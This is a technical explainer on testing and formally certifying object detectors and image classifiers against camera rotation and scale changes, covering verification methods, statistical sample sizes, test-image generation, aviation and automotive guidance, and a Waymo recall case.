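Rotation is an unusually easy shift to prepare for. Developers know that cameras tilt, and they can describe the change with a single number. They can generate test images at any angle from existing photographs and compute most of the labels. None of this is true of an unknown shift, such as a new type of vehicle or an unfamiliar combination of glare and road spray.

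A detector that fails on rotated images shows that a model can score well on familiar photographs and still do poorly on images that people would find about as easy. The failure is also evidence against any claim that the detector has learned to recognise objects however they are presented. If its developers never tested it on rotated images, they may also have left out other foreseeable conditions. The failure does not show how much accuracy the detector would lose in fog, because the loss depends on the kind of change and on what the training set contained.

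Success under rotation is even weaker evidence of robustness to unknown shifts. Rotation training greatly improved YOLO26M's results on rotated objects but left its score on swapped backgrounds practically unchanged. A developer can therefore pass a rotation test by training for it, without making the detector any more reliable elsewhere. The test can indicate how a detector handles changes it wasn't prepared for only if the detector wasn't trained on rotated images.

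## Can robustness be proved for a whole range of angles and scales?

Researchers can prove that a small image classifier gives the right label at every angle or size within a range. For larger classifiers, the proofs cover fewer images or hold only with high probability. Nobody appears to have produced a comparable proof for a full-size detector.

A test on a grid of angles, such as Engstrom and colleagues' two-degree steps, leaves the angles in between unchecked. If a classifier fails only between 4.3 and 4.6 degrees, a test at every whole degree will miss the failure. A finer grid narrows the gaps but never closes them, because bilinear interpolation makes pixel values change continuously with the angle. (If software copies the nearest pixel instead of blending neighbours, a range of angles produces only finitely many images, and testing them all is a proof.)

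A proof has to establish that

f(g(θ)) = c for every θ from a to b,

where g(θ) is the image turned by θ, f is the classifier and c is the correct class.

### Bounding every pixel

The founding method for linear bounds is DeepG, by Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. It encloses the value of each pixel between two straight lines that hold at every angle in the range. To find the lower line, DeepG

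1. calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles,
2. finds the line that stays below all these values and is as close to them as possible on average,
3. calculates how far the true value could fall below the line between the samples, and lowers the line by that amount.

The upper line follows the same way. The table shows the paper's example, one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by 0 to 45 degrees, with angles φ in radians.

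| φ | Pixel value | First line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | Corrected line, 0.97 − 0.90φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The first line fits all five samples but is wrong near zero, where it exceeds 1, the highest value a pixel can have. The third step lowers the line by 0.10.

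That step relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between pixel value and line can change with the angle. If the gap is r at the middle of an interval of width w, it is at least r − Lw/2 throughout the interval. With L = 0.02 per degree and intervals of 0.1 degrees, the gap can shrink by at most 0.001 between the middle and either end. A finite number of calculations therefore covers every angle.

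A verification program then passes the lines through the network. Weighted sums of lines are still lines, but nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, need new enclosing lines, which loosen the bounds. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

An earlier method gave each pixel only a fixed minimum and maximum, ignoring that all pixels turn by the same angle. Suppose that, as t goes from 0 to 1, pixel A lies between 0.2 + 0.6t and 0.3 + 0.6t, and pixel B between 0.1 + 0.6t and 0.2 + 0.6t. The correct class leads by A − B + 0.05. With fixed limits, A could be 0.2 while B is 0.8, so the lead could be −0.55 and the proof fails. With the limits that vary with t, the lead is at least 0.05 at every t.

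Balunović and colleagues compared the two methods on small classifiers. The percentages refer to images that the classifier labelled correctly before any change.

| Images and change | Failure found by 100 random tests | Proved with fixed limits | Proved with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Clothing, size change up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
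| Digits, rotation up to 5°, size up to 5%, slight brightness and contrast changes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

The classifier may still be robust on an image without a proof, since the bounds may be too loose. The true share of robust images lies between the share proved robust and the share on which testing found no failure. For CIFAR-10, only 1.4% of images remain undecided, but for the combined changes 66% do.

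Training affects how much one can prove about a network. For digits moved by up to two pixels, Balunović and colleagues proved robustness for 12% of images after standard training, 46.5% after training on shifted copies, and 77% after training on shifted copies and against pixel noise. Noise training alone hardly reduced the share of images for which random testing found failures, from 52% to 45.5%. It helps mainly with the proof, because the region between the lines resembles a set of noisy images.

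### Splitting the range

A pixel's value can rise and fall several times over 30 degrees of rotation but changes almost linearly over one degree, so lines fit much better on short intervals. A verifier can split the range, prove each piece separately and combine the results. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) introduced Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's step-by-step optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. The table shows results for digits turned by up to 30 degrees.

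| Method | Width of each interval | Images proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

The classifier was right on 98% of the unrotated images, so with one-degree intervals the proof covers every image it classified correctly. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The fastest Super-DeepG run also used far fewer sample angles, without reducing the number of proofs.

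Another option is to tighten the bounds instead of shortening the intervals. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel's value between lines made of several straight segments. Cohen and colleagues report that this method proved robustness for 91% of the digits with six-degree intervals but took 28.3 seconds per image.

Larger networks are much harder to verify. In 2019, the verifier took 1,652 seconds per image to check a ResNet-18, whose ordinary accuracy was 40.2%, against rotations of only two degrees. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Super-DeepG proved robustness to five-degree rotations for 18% of images, at 3.73 seconds each.

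*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds the effect of moving the camera itself, for scenes that are roughly flat. On a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, the method proved robustness for 16% of images when the camera moved by 10 centimetres and for 1% when it turned by one degree. The paper presents these low rates as evidence of limited robustness, but loose bounds could also partly explain them.

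### Voting over random changes

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks because it treats the classifier as a black box. Like Engstrom and colleagues' voting system, it returns the most common label among many randomly changed copies of an image. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, applied this to rotation by drawing the angles from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, the vote stays the same for all rotations up to

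r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Turning the input by a few degrees moves the centre of the random angles by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share of votes cannot change much.

Suppose σ is 10 degrees and 9,200 of 10,000 copies receive the label "dog". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 0.91, so no other label can have a probability above 0.09. The formula then gives r = 13.4 degrees. The guarantee is statistical, because a misleading sample can make the bound wrong in up to 0.1% of such calculations. It also applies only to the voting system, not to a single run of the network.

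This argument fails when rotation involves interpolation. The formula holds only if turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives the same result as turning it by 30 degrees once, but each turn blends neighbouring pixels, so the two images differ slightly. Fischer and colleagues calculated a limit on this difference and made the inner classifier robust to pixel changes of that size by taking a second vote over copies with random pixel noise. They proved robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of images in a simplified version of ImageNet.

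A deployed system receives only the tilted image, not the upright original. Proofs such as DeepG's start from the original, so they can be used to estimate how often a classifier is robust, but not to prove that it is robust for a particular incoming image. One of Fischer and colleagues' methods can prove this by working out every original that could have produced the tilted image, but it requires a lot of computation, and tight guarantees are hard to obtain.

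Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, deal with interpolation differently. For rotation and size changes they do not vote over angles at all. Their method

1. turns the image to a series of evenly spaced angles,
2. lets the classifier vote on noisy copies at each angle, which gives a distance R, the size of pixel change that cannot alter the vote,
3. uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate M, the greatest distance between the image at any angle in the range and the image at the nearest sampled angle.

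If the vote is correct at every sampled angle and M is smaller than every R, the grid test proves that the vote is correct over the whole range, with a small chance of error.

The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The search for failures combined random and gradient-based methods.

| Change | Classifier | Original images | No failure found by search | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
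| Rotation up to 30° | Ordinary | 74.4% | 37.0% | – |
| Rotation up to 30° | Smoothed | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| Size change up to 30% | Ordinary | 74.4% | 49.8% | – |
| Size change up to 30% | Smoothed | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

Obtaining the guarantee greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Under size changes, the ordinary classifier even withstood the search more often than the smoothed one, though the search may have missed some of the ordinary classifier's failures. Each proof took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

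### From labels to boxes

All these proofs concern a single label, but a proof for a detector has to cover a variable number of boxes, the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification of detectors does not yet extend to large models and data sets.

Selection rules are difficult to verify because a small change in scores can alter which box is kept. If the possible scores of two overlapping boxes are 0.60 to 0.70 and 0.65 to 0.75, either could suppress the other, and the proof has to cover both outcomes. Ten independent comparisons of this kind would create 1,024 cases.

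Even for one box, the verifier has to turn limits on four coordinates into a limit on IoU. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents an exact way to do this. IoU rises as any edge of the predicted box approaches the corresponding true edge, so the box with the lowest IoU has every edge at one end of its interval. With four edges and two ends each, there are at most 16 boxes to check.

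For example, suppose the true box measures 100 by 50 pixels and each predicted edge can be off by up to 5 pixels. The worst of the 16 boxes is the smallest, at 90 by 40, with an IoU of 3,600/5,000 = 0.72. A simpler method bounds each part of the formula separately, combining the overlap of the smallest box (3,600) with the area of the largest (6,600), which gives 3,600/(5,000 + 6,600 − 3,600) = 0.45. If the required IoU were 0.5, the simpler method's proof would fail, even though no single box has both values.

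When Cohen and colleagues tested runway images with slight pixel noise, exact bounds raised the share of boxes proved robust from 25.0% to 97.2%. When the noise doubled, the share fell to 27.8%. The network was very small and returned only four coordinates, so the test involved no scores, competing boxes or duplicate removal. The test also covered only noise, brightness and contrast, and assumed that the true box stays in place. Rotation or rescaling changes the true box too, so a verifier would have to bound the IoU between two boxes that both change.

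Other work covers parts of the problem. For systems that combine several sensors, *COMMIT* (2024) derives a lower bound on IoU when a box's position, size and angle are all uncertain. Median smoothing, described in *LipSSD*, gives guarantees for a detector's boxes and classes against small pixel changes, not rotation. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks that locate particular points on an object, and tests them with objects that cover part of the image.

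### A runway detector under camera roll

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, August 2026) is the closest study to a deployed detector. It examines a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing. YOLOv8-Pose, trained on the landing images of LARDv2, finds the runway and its four corners. The system keeps the detection with the highest confidence, if it is at least 0.25, and a geometric solver uses the corners' known locations on the ground to calculate the aircraft's position.

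Rolling the camera does not move the aircraft, so the correct position stays the same. They checked whether the position error stays at or below 1,000 metres for every roll angle and contrast setting in the range. A missed runway counts as an error of 5,000 metres. The 1,000-metre limit is generous, because the median error on unchanged images was about 200 metres.

They searched for the worst setting with GeoRobust, a program based on an algorithm called DIRECT. It divides the range into pieces, measures the error at the centre of each, and keeps splitting the pieces that look most dangerous. The greatest possible error in a piece of width w is

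error at the centre + L × w/2.

DeepG can calculate its L, but here L is unknown, so DIRECT splits every piece that would have the highest limit for some value of L. Suppose piece A is 10 degrees wide with an error of 300 metres at its centre, and piece B is 2 degrees wide with an error of 500 metres at its centre. B has the higher limit if L is 20 metres per degree (520 metres against 400), but A does if L is 100 (800 against 600), so DIRECT splits both.

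This is a search, not a proof. With L unknown, no finite number of steps gives an upper limit on the error. The guarantee is that the search would eventually approach the true worst case, and it depends on three conditions:

- The same detection stays on top throughout the range.
- The corner positions change at a limited rate.
- The corners never form an arrangement for which the solver becomes unstable.

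Theau and Ducoffe state that the second condition holds for YOLO. The first does not hold whenever the detector switches to another box or loses the runway, which are among the failures that matter most. They give points in one plane as an example of an unstable arrangement, and a runway's corners lie almost in one plane. The failures the search found are still valid, because anyone can check the specific image and setting that produced each one.

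The tests used 100 images, with roll ranges from ±2 to ±30 degrees. Some also varied contrast, by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1 in the mildest case and 0.4 to 2.5 in the most extreme. In the most extreme case, the search found a failure for nearly every image. With roll up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4, the median worst error passed 1,000 metres within 2 seconds of computing per image. A gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres and did worse than random sampling in the tests that varied both roll and contrast. Within 2,600 metres of the runway, a roll range of about 15 degrees was enough to make more than 90% of images fail, compared with about 30 degrees at longer distances.

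Two of the study's claims are stronger than its method supports. It reports that ten rounds reduced the area that could contain the worst case by more than 80%, and treats the rest as safe. But suppose a piece C is as wide as A, with an error of 290 metres at its centre. Standard DIRECT would not select C in that round, because A has a higher limit at every L, but C could still contain the worst angle. The study also describes a zone of guaranteed robustness where attacks found no failure up to 45 degrees, but the attacks could have missed one.

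### New scenes and real cameras

Even a complete proof applies only to the images that were checked. If a verifier proves robustness for 98 of 100 randomly chosen images, it could probably do so for between 93% and 99.8% of all images of the same kind. That range is a statistical estimate, even though the 98 individual results are proved, and it does not cover a new airport or snow if the sample included neither.

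The proofs also depend on the formula used to model the rotation or change in scale. Rotating an image in software leaves empty corners, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* reports better robustness when they are filled with repeated image content than when the filling leaves stark borders. A camera that rolls leaves no empty corners, but it records new light, its lens may distort the edges, and its movement can blur the picture. Enlarging a stored image adds no detail, whereas a camera on an approaching aircraft captures new markings on the runway. A proof for the software version covers the real camera only if the real image lies within the calculated bounds, which none of these studies tested.

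## How should deployed perception be tested for these shifts?

Testers should work out which camera angles and object sizes a system will meet, make test images across that whole range, and record how often and for how long the detector loses each object. A sensible order is:

1. Derive the range of angles and sizes from the operating conditions. A range copied from a benchmark may leave out angles that the camera will reach.
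2. Fix the limits for passing before the first test, because it is tempting to choose limits that the detector happens to meet.
3. Make the test images and check the method itself. Otherwise black corners or blur could cause some of the misses.
4. Compute the true boxes from the objects' outlines. Ill-fitting boxes make a good detector fail.
5. Cover the range evenly, then search it for failures. Even coverage shows how common failures are, and a search finds rare ones.
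6. Score every object at every setting, in video as well as in single images, because averages hide objects that the detector loses at only a few angles.
7. Test the whole system, since a miss is dangerous only if it changes what the system does.
8. Repeat the tests after every change, and monitor the system in use. A new lens changes the size of every object, and camera mountings work loose.

### Ranges of angle and size

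An object's height in the image follows from similar triangles:

h = fH / d,

where H is its real height, d its distance along the camera's viewing axis, and f the focal length in pixels. To get f, divide the focal length of the lens by the spacing of the sensor's pixels. A 6 mm lens on a sensor with 0.006 mm pixels has f = 1,000. The table gives heights in pixels for this camera. The last column assumes that the system shrinks its frames from 1,920 to 640 pixels in width before detection.

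| Distance | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1.1 m | Adult after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 | 110 | 57 |
| 50 m | 34 | 22 | 11 |
| 60 m | 28 | 18 | 9 |

The operating conditions determine the greatest distance at which the detector should be tested. A car at 80 km/h that takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 58 m to stop, so it has to detect people at 60 m. At that distance an adult is 28 pixels tall, but a child may be only 18 pixels tall, or 6 after the frame is downscaled. The test should include people as small as the child, since testing only down to adult height would be too easy.

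Several sources of roll can add up. Suppose a car's camera can be installed up to 1 degree off level, and the car may drive with two wheels on a kerb 15 cm high. If its wheels are 1.5 m apart, the kerb tilts it by 5.7 degrees, so the camera can roll by nearly 7 degrees. Testing up to 10 degrees in both directions would cover this range and show whether recall drops sharply just outside it. A drone whose camera banks with it needs testing over a much wider range.

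People can appear tilted even when the camera does not roll. If a camera with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels points 20 degrees downwards, the images of all vertical lines in the scene converge on a point f / tan 20° = 2,747 pixels below the image centre. A person who appears level with the centre but 800 pixels to the side then leans by 16 degrees. Surveillance cameras and drones often point downwards, so the range of rotations used to test their detectors has to include this lean.

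In its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises developers to test a model's stability using changes whose strength is representative of operating conditions.

Testers should state their ranges in degrees and pixels rather than in numbered severity levels, which Becker and colleagues found to be inconsistent.

### Making the test images

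Each way of making test images suits different changes:

| Method | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turning or resizing whole photographs | Camera roll, new lens or resolution | Empty corners and blur |
| Turning or resizing one object in a photograph | Overturned or distant objects | Traces of cutting and pasting |
| Simulation | Rare or dangerous scenes | Rendered images differ from camera images |
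| Filming with a tilted camera | Real lens, light and motion blur | Slow, so few scenes |

Testers can rotate thousands of photographs by any angle in software, then check a few of those angles by filming. For example, they could film a street scene with the camera rolled by 0, 5 and 10 degrees, rotate the upright frames by 5 and 10 degrees in software, and compare the detector's recall on the filmed and software-rotated frames. Similar recall at each angle would support using software for the angles in between.

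Starting from a larger photograph avoids empty corners. To cut out a frame of w by h pixels at an angle a, testers need a photograph at least

w cos a + h sin a

pixels wide and

w sin a + h cos a

pixels high. A frame of 1,280×720 pixels turned by 10 degrees needs 1,386×931, which fits inside a photograph of 1,920×1,080. For the upright comparison, testers can cut a frame of the same size from the middle of the same photograph.

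Interpolation also blurs a rotated image slightly. Testers can measure how this blur affects the detector by rotating an image by 7 degrees, rotating it back, and running the detector on the result. Suppose recall is 92% on the original images, 91% after the round trip and 80% on the rotated images. Blur then explains about one point of the 12-point loss, and probably less, because the round trip interpolates each image twice and the test rotation does so only once.

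Object editing needs a similar check. Testers can cut out an object, fill the hole, and paste the object back in its old position without turning it. If recall falls, the editing itself is causing misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues filled the holes in their COCO photographs with LaMa, a network designed for removing objects from images.

Testers can imitate distance by shrinking a sharp photograph. Halving a 3,840-pixel-wide photograph gives a 1,920-pixel-wide frame in which every object is half as tall. Area interpolation suits this step because a sensor pixel also averages the light that falls on it. The frame should then go through the deployed system's own resizing, since the resizing method alone can greatly change a detector's accuracy.

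After computing the ground-truth boxes from the rotated outlines, testers should look at a sample of the rotated images with the boxes drawn on them. Boxes that were rotated the wrong way or not at all will be easy to spot.

### Grids, random samples and evolutionary search

Roll and size are only two numbers, so a grid can cover them. Steps of one degree from −10 to 10 give 21 angles, and steps of 5% between 170 and 28 pixels give 38 sizes, which makes 798 settings for each photograph. A detector that processes 100 images a second would test 1,000 photographs at every setting in a little over two hours.

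Grids become impractical when testers add other kinds of change. Ten values each for horizontal position, vertical position, brightness and blur would raise the 798 settings to nearly 8 million. Random sampling works with any number of changes. If the samples match how often each condition occurs in use, it also estimates the average miss rate. However, many runs are wasted on settings that the detector handles easily.

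An evolutionary search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, applied one to three YOLO11 detectors that find screws for a robot that takes old laptops apart. Their method, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one each for its radius and softness, and three for its colour. The search uses an established algorithm called NSGA-II:

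1. Draw 40 patches at random and run the detector on an image with each one.
2. Score each patch on the confidence of the correct detections, the IoU of their boxes, and the patch's own size and strength. Lower is better for all three.
3. Prefer patches that no other patch beats overall, meaning that none is at least as good on every score and better on one. Among these, prefer the ones least like the rest.
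4. Combine and slightly alter the preferred patches to make new ones, and repeat for 500 generations.

This takes 20,000 detector runs per image, and the researchers gave random search the same number. They counted a failure if the detector missed a screw or other labelled part, gave it the wrong class, misplaced its box or returned conflicting boxes. The table shows the share of the resulting patches that caused a failure.

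| Detector's training images | Evolutionary search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and non-screw objects | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Extended set with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The evolutionary search found about 3 to 7 times as many failures, and the patches that caused them were smaller or weaker on average. These percentages don't measure how often the detectors would miss objects in use, because the search looked for harmful patches but also kept faint, harmless ones that scored well on size and strength. The images also came from the detectors' own training sets, so the study did not test the detectors on new images.

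For roll and size alone, a grid is simple and leaves only small gaps. An evolutionary search is more promising when roll and size vary together with position, lighting and blur, but it is untested for that purpose. Isaku and colleagues did not rotate or resize anything, or compare their evolutionary search with a grid. Such a search might work better than gradient search, which got stuck at low local maxima when Engstrom and colleagues rotated images. An evolutionary search with 40 candidates can explore several maxima at once.

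### What to report

Testers should report recall at the deployed system's confidence threshold, separately for each band of angles and sizes. They should also report the number of false alarms.

Detectors should be tested on combined shifts as well as on each shift separately. Suppose a detector finds 98% of large upright pedestrians, 90% of small upright ones, and 95% of large ones when the camera rolls. If the two effects multiply, as they roughly did for most of the classifiers Abbas and Deny tested, recall on small pedestrians with a rolled camera should be 0.90 × 0.95 / 0.98, or 87%. A measured recall of 75% would mean that the two shifts together do more damage than the separate tests predict.

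Errors in the box matter even when the detector finds the object, because some systems use box height to estimate distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m adult at 60 m is 28.3 pixels tall. A box 3 pixels too tall gives an estimated distance of 54 m, and one 3 pixels too short gives 67 m. If roll changes the box height by a few pixels from frame to frame, the pedestrian appears to move back and forth. Testers should report how box height and position vary with angle, as well as the average IoU.

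For each object, the report should state the angle at which the detector first failed, or that it found the object at every angle. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, apply this idea to weather and lighting. They increase the intensity of an effect such as fog until the detector fails, then average that intensity over all images. Averaged over seven conditions, Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9% of the maximum intensity and the YOLO versions at about 43%.

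For roll, the corresponding measure is the smallest angle at which the detector loses an object. Testers have to increase the angle in small steps from zero, because a binary search can miss the first failure. If a detector loses a pedestrian between 3 and 4 degrees and again beyond 8, a search that tries 10 degrees, then 5, then 7.5 will converge on 8. Averaging this measure across objects can also mislead, because an average of 9 degrees is compatible with some pedestrians disappearing at 2. The angle by which the detector has lost 5% of objects at least once is more useful for safety.

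In video, how long a detector loses an object matters as much as how many frames it misses. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of 300 frames, filmed at 30 frames a second. Simple tracking can bridge isolated misses, which each last a thirtieth of a second, but if all 30 are consecutive, the pedestrian goes undetected for a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. Recall is 90% in both cases, so testers should also report the longest gap in detection for each pedestrian and compare level driving with driving in which the camera rolls.

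### How many objects?

If a detector's true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 trials. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, testers need 2,995 trials without a miss.

Each band of angles and sizes needs its own trials. Twenty bands would take 5,980 objects, or 299 per band. Each band's test would still have up to a 5% chance of passing a detector that should fail, so one or more of the twenty results could easily be wrong. Testing 597 objects per band would give 95% confidence in all twenty results together.

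A separate encounter with a different person, preferably at another place and time, is a better trial than another frame of the same video, because neighbouring frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames can show one pedestrian for ten seconds, and a detector that finds her in one frame will probably find her in the next. Turning one photograph to 299 angles doesn't produce independent trials either. Because detectors often miss a distant person in a single frame, testers could count an encounter as a miss only if the detector fails to find the person for longer than, say, half a second.

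The encounters also have to be a random sample of the operating conditions. Images that an evolutionary search selected because the detector failed on them cannot be used to estimate a miss rate. The data should also be new to the detector. For safety-related uses, EASA asks that test data share no data point with the training or validation data, and come from real recordings where possible. It warns that if developers change the data or training after a failed test, they may need a new test set, because they have in effect used the old one to develop the model.

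### Tests without labels

Labelling thousands of encounters is expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids the labels by checking whether a model's outputs for related inputs are consistent. For rotation, the boxes should turn with the image, a property called equivariance. A tester runs the detector on a frame and on a rotated copy, rotates the first set of boxes by the same angle, and compares the two sets. If a car has a box in only one set, the detector has made a mistake in one of the two images.

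At oblique angles, the correct upright box is uncertain, so testers can compare box centres, require only loose overlap, or limit strict comparisons to quarter turns.

Metamorphic tests cannot detect an error that a detector makes on both the original and the transformed image. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both, the outputs agree and the test passes. A detector that never returned a box would pass every time. Pettersen and Zhu define a failure as a departure from the output on the unchanged image, so their measure has the same weakness when used without labels. Metamorphic tests are useful for finding suspicious frames in large amounts of unlabelled video, but testers need a labelled sample to measure how many objects the detector misses every time.

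They can also give an early warning. Isaku and colleagues found that some colour patches that caused no failure still changed the confidence by more than 0.05. This was true of 17.8% of such patches with the first detector in the table, 9.8% with the second and about 1% with the third. These changes are harmless by themselves, but a score that moves this easily may cross the threshold under a slightly stronger change. Their second relation compares box quality before and after the change, and it needs labels because they measure quality by IoU with the true box.

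### What the NRTK toolkit offers

NRTK (2026), the Natural Robustness Toolkit, is free software for changing test images in ways that imitate real operating conditions. It can rotate, resize, crop and shift images, and simulate effects of the camera and its surroundings. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches operating risks to these functions, for example image jitter to high-frequency vibration, lens distortion to a radial distortion model, and limited resolution to a sensor model with settings such as focal length. Some of the listed risks have no function yet. According to checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, the toolkit can also generate a series of changes along one or more dimensions, such as a grid of angles and sizes.

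The argument for such software is that exhaustive test data is prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible to collect, according to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*. The same document argues that ordinary augmentation software provides rotation and scaling but not physical effects specific to a sensor. Those effects matter most when the lens or sensor changes, because this alters blur and noise as well as the size of objects.

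NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations* demonstrates a test of a small YOLO11 detector on one drone photograph. The test is metamorphic because it uses the detector's own output on the unchanged photograph (15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and a motorcycle) as ground truth. The photograph is then rotated to 30 angles across 360 degrees. AP50 falls below 0.2 at about 30 degrees.

This example demonstrates the software rather than providing evidence about the detector. It uses a single photograph with a black border, and AP is averaged over four classes, so missing the one motorcycle lowers AP as much as missing all 15 cars. The results for shifted images also look wrong, because AP falls to zero once the program is allowed to move the photograph by about 20 pixels in each direction. The tutorial suggests that the black border may be responsible, but a shift of that size blackens less than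 6% of the 960×540 image. The drop would be easier to explain if the reference boxes had not moved with the image.

The tutorial's check could not detect such an error. It runs the unchanged photograph and confirms that AP is 1, which would be true whether or not the boxes move correctly. Drawing the reference boxes on a shifted image would show whether they do.

### Retesting and monitoring

Any change to the detector or camera can invalidate earlier results. Replacing a lens of f = 1,000 with one of f = 700 makes an adult at 50 m look as small as one at 71 m did before, so a detector that worked up to 60 m may now work only up to 42 m. Developers often compress a trained model to run on small hardware, and EASA asks them to check how each conversion affects the model's behaviour. New tests are also needed after changes to the confidence threshold, the resizing method or the camera mounting.

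Replaying old failures is a quick first check, but it is not enough, because it can make a new detector look much more robust than it is. Isaku and colleagues applied the patches found for their first two detectors to the third, on 25 new photographs. Only 0.8% and 2.4% of those patches, respectively, caused failures. When the researchers ran a new search against the third detector on the same photographs, 15.2% of the resulting patches caused failures.

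A deployed system has no labels, but it can record whether it is still within the tested range. An inertial sensor can detect when the camera rolls more than 10 degrees. If the sensor is fixed to the car rather than the camera, it will not detect a bent camera mounting. The vertical edges of buildings can reveal one, because their tilt near the centre of the image should average close to zero over many kilometres of driving. Operators can also count how often objects briefly disappear from the detector's output and return, and how often radar or lidar detects an object that the camera missed.

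In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how, after deployment, they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

### Guidance and standards

EASA's Issue 02 sets more specific objectives, under which developers should verify that a model is stable across all its operating conditions, including ordinary, edge and corner cases. They should also test it in adverse conditions, on inputs outside its expected distribution, and on "adversarial" cases that do not follow from the requirements but may affect its behaviour. The examples given are sensor noise, snow and fog. They do not include camera roll, which clearly belongs in the tests if the aircraft will bank. EASA considers formal methods promising but, so far, limited to local evaluations.

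EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of this guidance, adding other AI techniques and more advanced automation, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act.

Road vehicles have separate standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function reaches its limits even though nothing has broken, which would include a detector missing a pedestrian when the camera tilts. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

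### From a missed box to a collision

The danger of a missed detection depends on the rest of the system. Testers can measure it by replaying recorded drives and deleting a pedestrian's box for a chosen time. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, needs 28 m to stop, and should first detect a pedestrian at 60 m, which leaves 32 m, or 2.3 seconds, to spare. If the detector misses her for the first half second, the car brakes later but still stops in time. If it misses her for the first three seconds and no other sensor reports her, the car cannot stop in time. Testers can then measure how often camera roll causes the detector to produce gaps that long.

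A system can also fail when its detector works. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle on 11 December 2023, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo self-driving car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup, and a second one struck it several minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. By 12 January 2024, Waymo had updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

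Waymo (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Neither account mentions a missed detection. The pickup had also turned about a vertical axis, which is a change of viewpoint, not an in-plane rotation.

A test that checked only bounding boxes might therefore have passed this system. To expose the fault, testers would have needed to include a vehicle moving in a direction other than the one it faces, and to check its predicted motion as well as its box. The second collision also shows why vehicles running the same software are not independent trials, since both cars made the same mistake about the same pickup.
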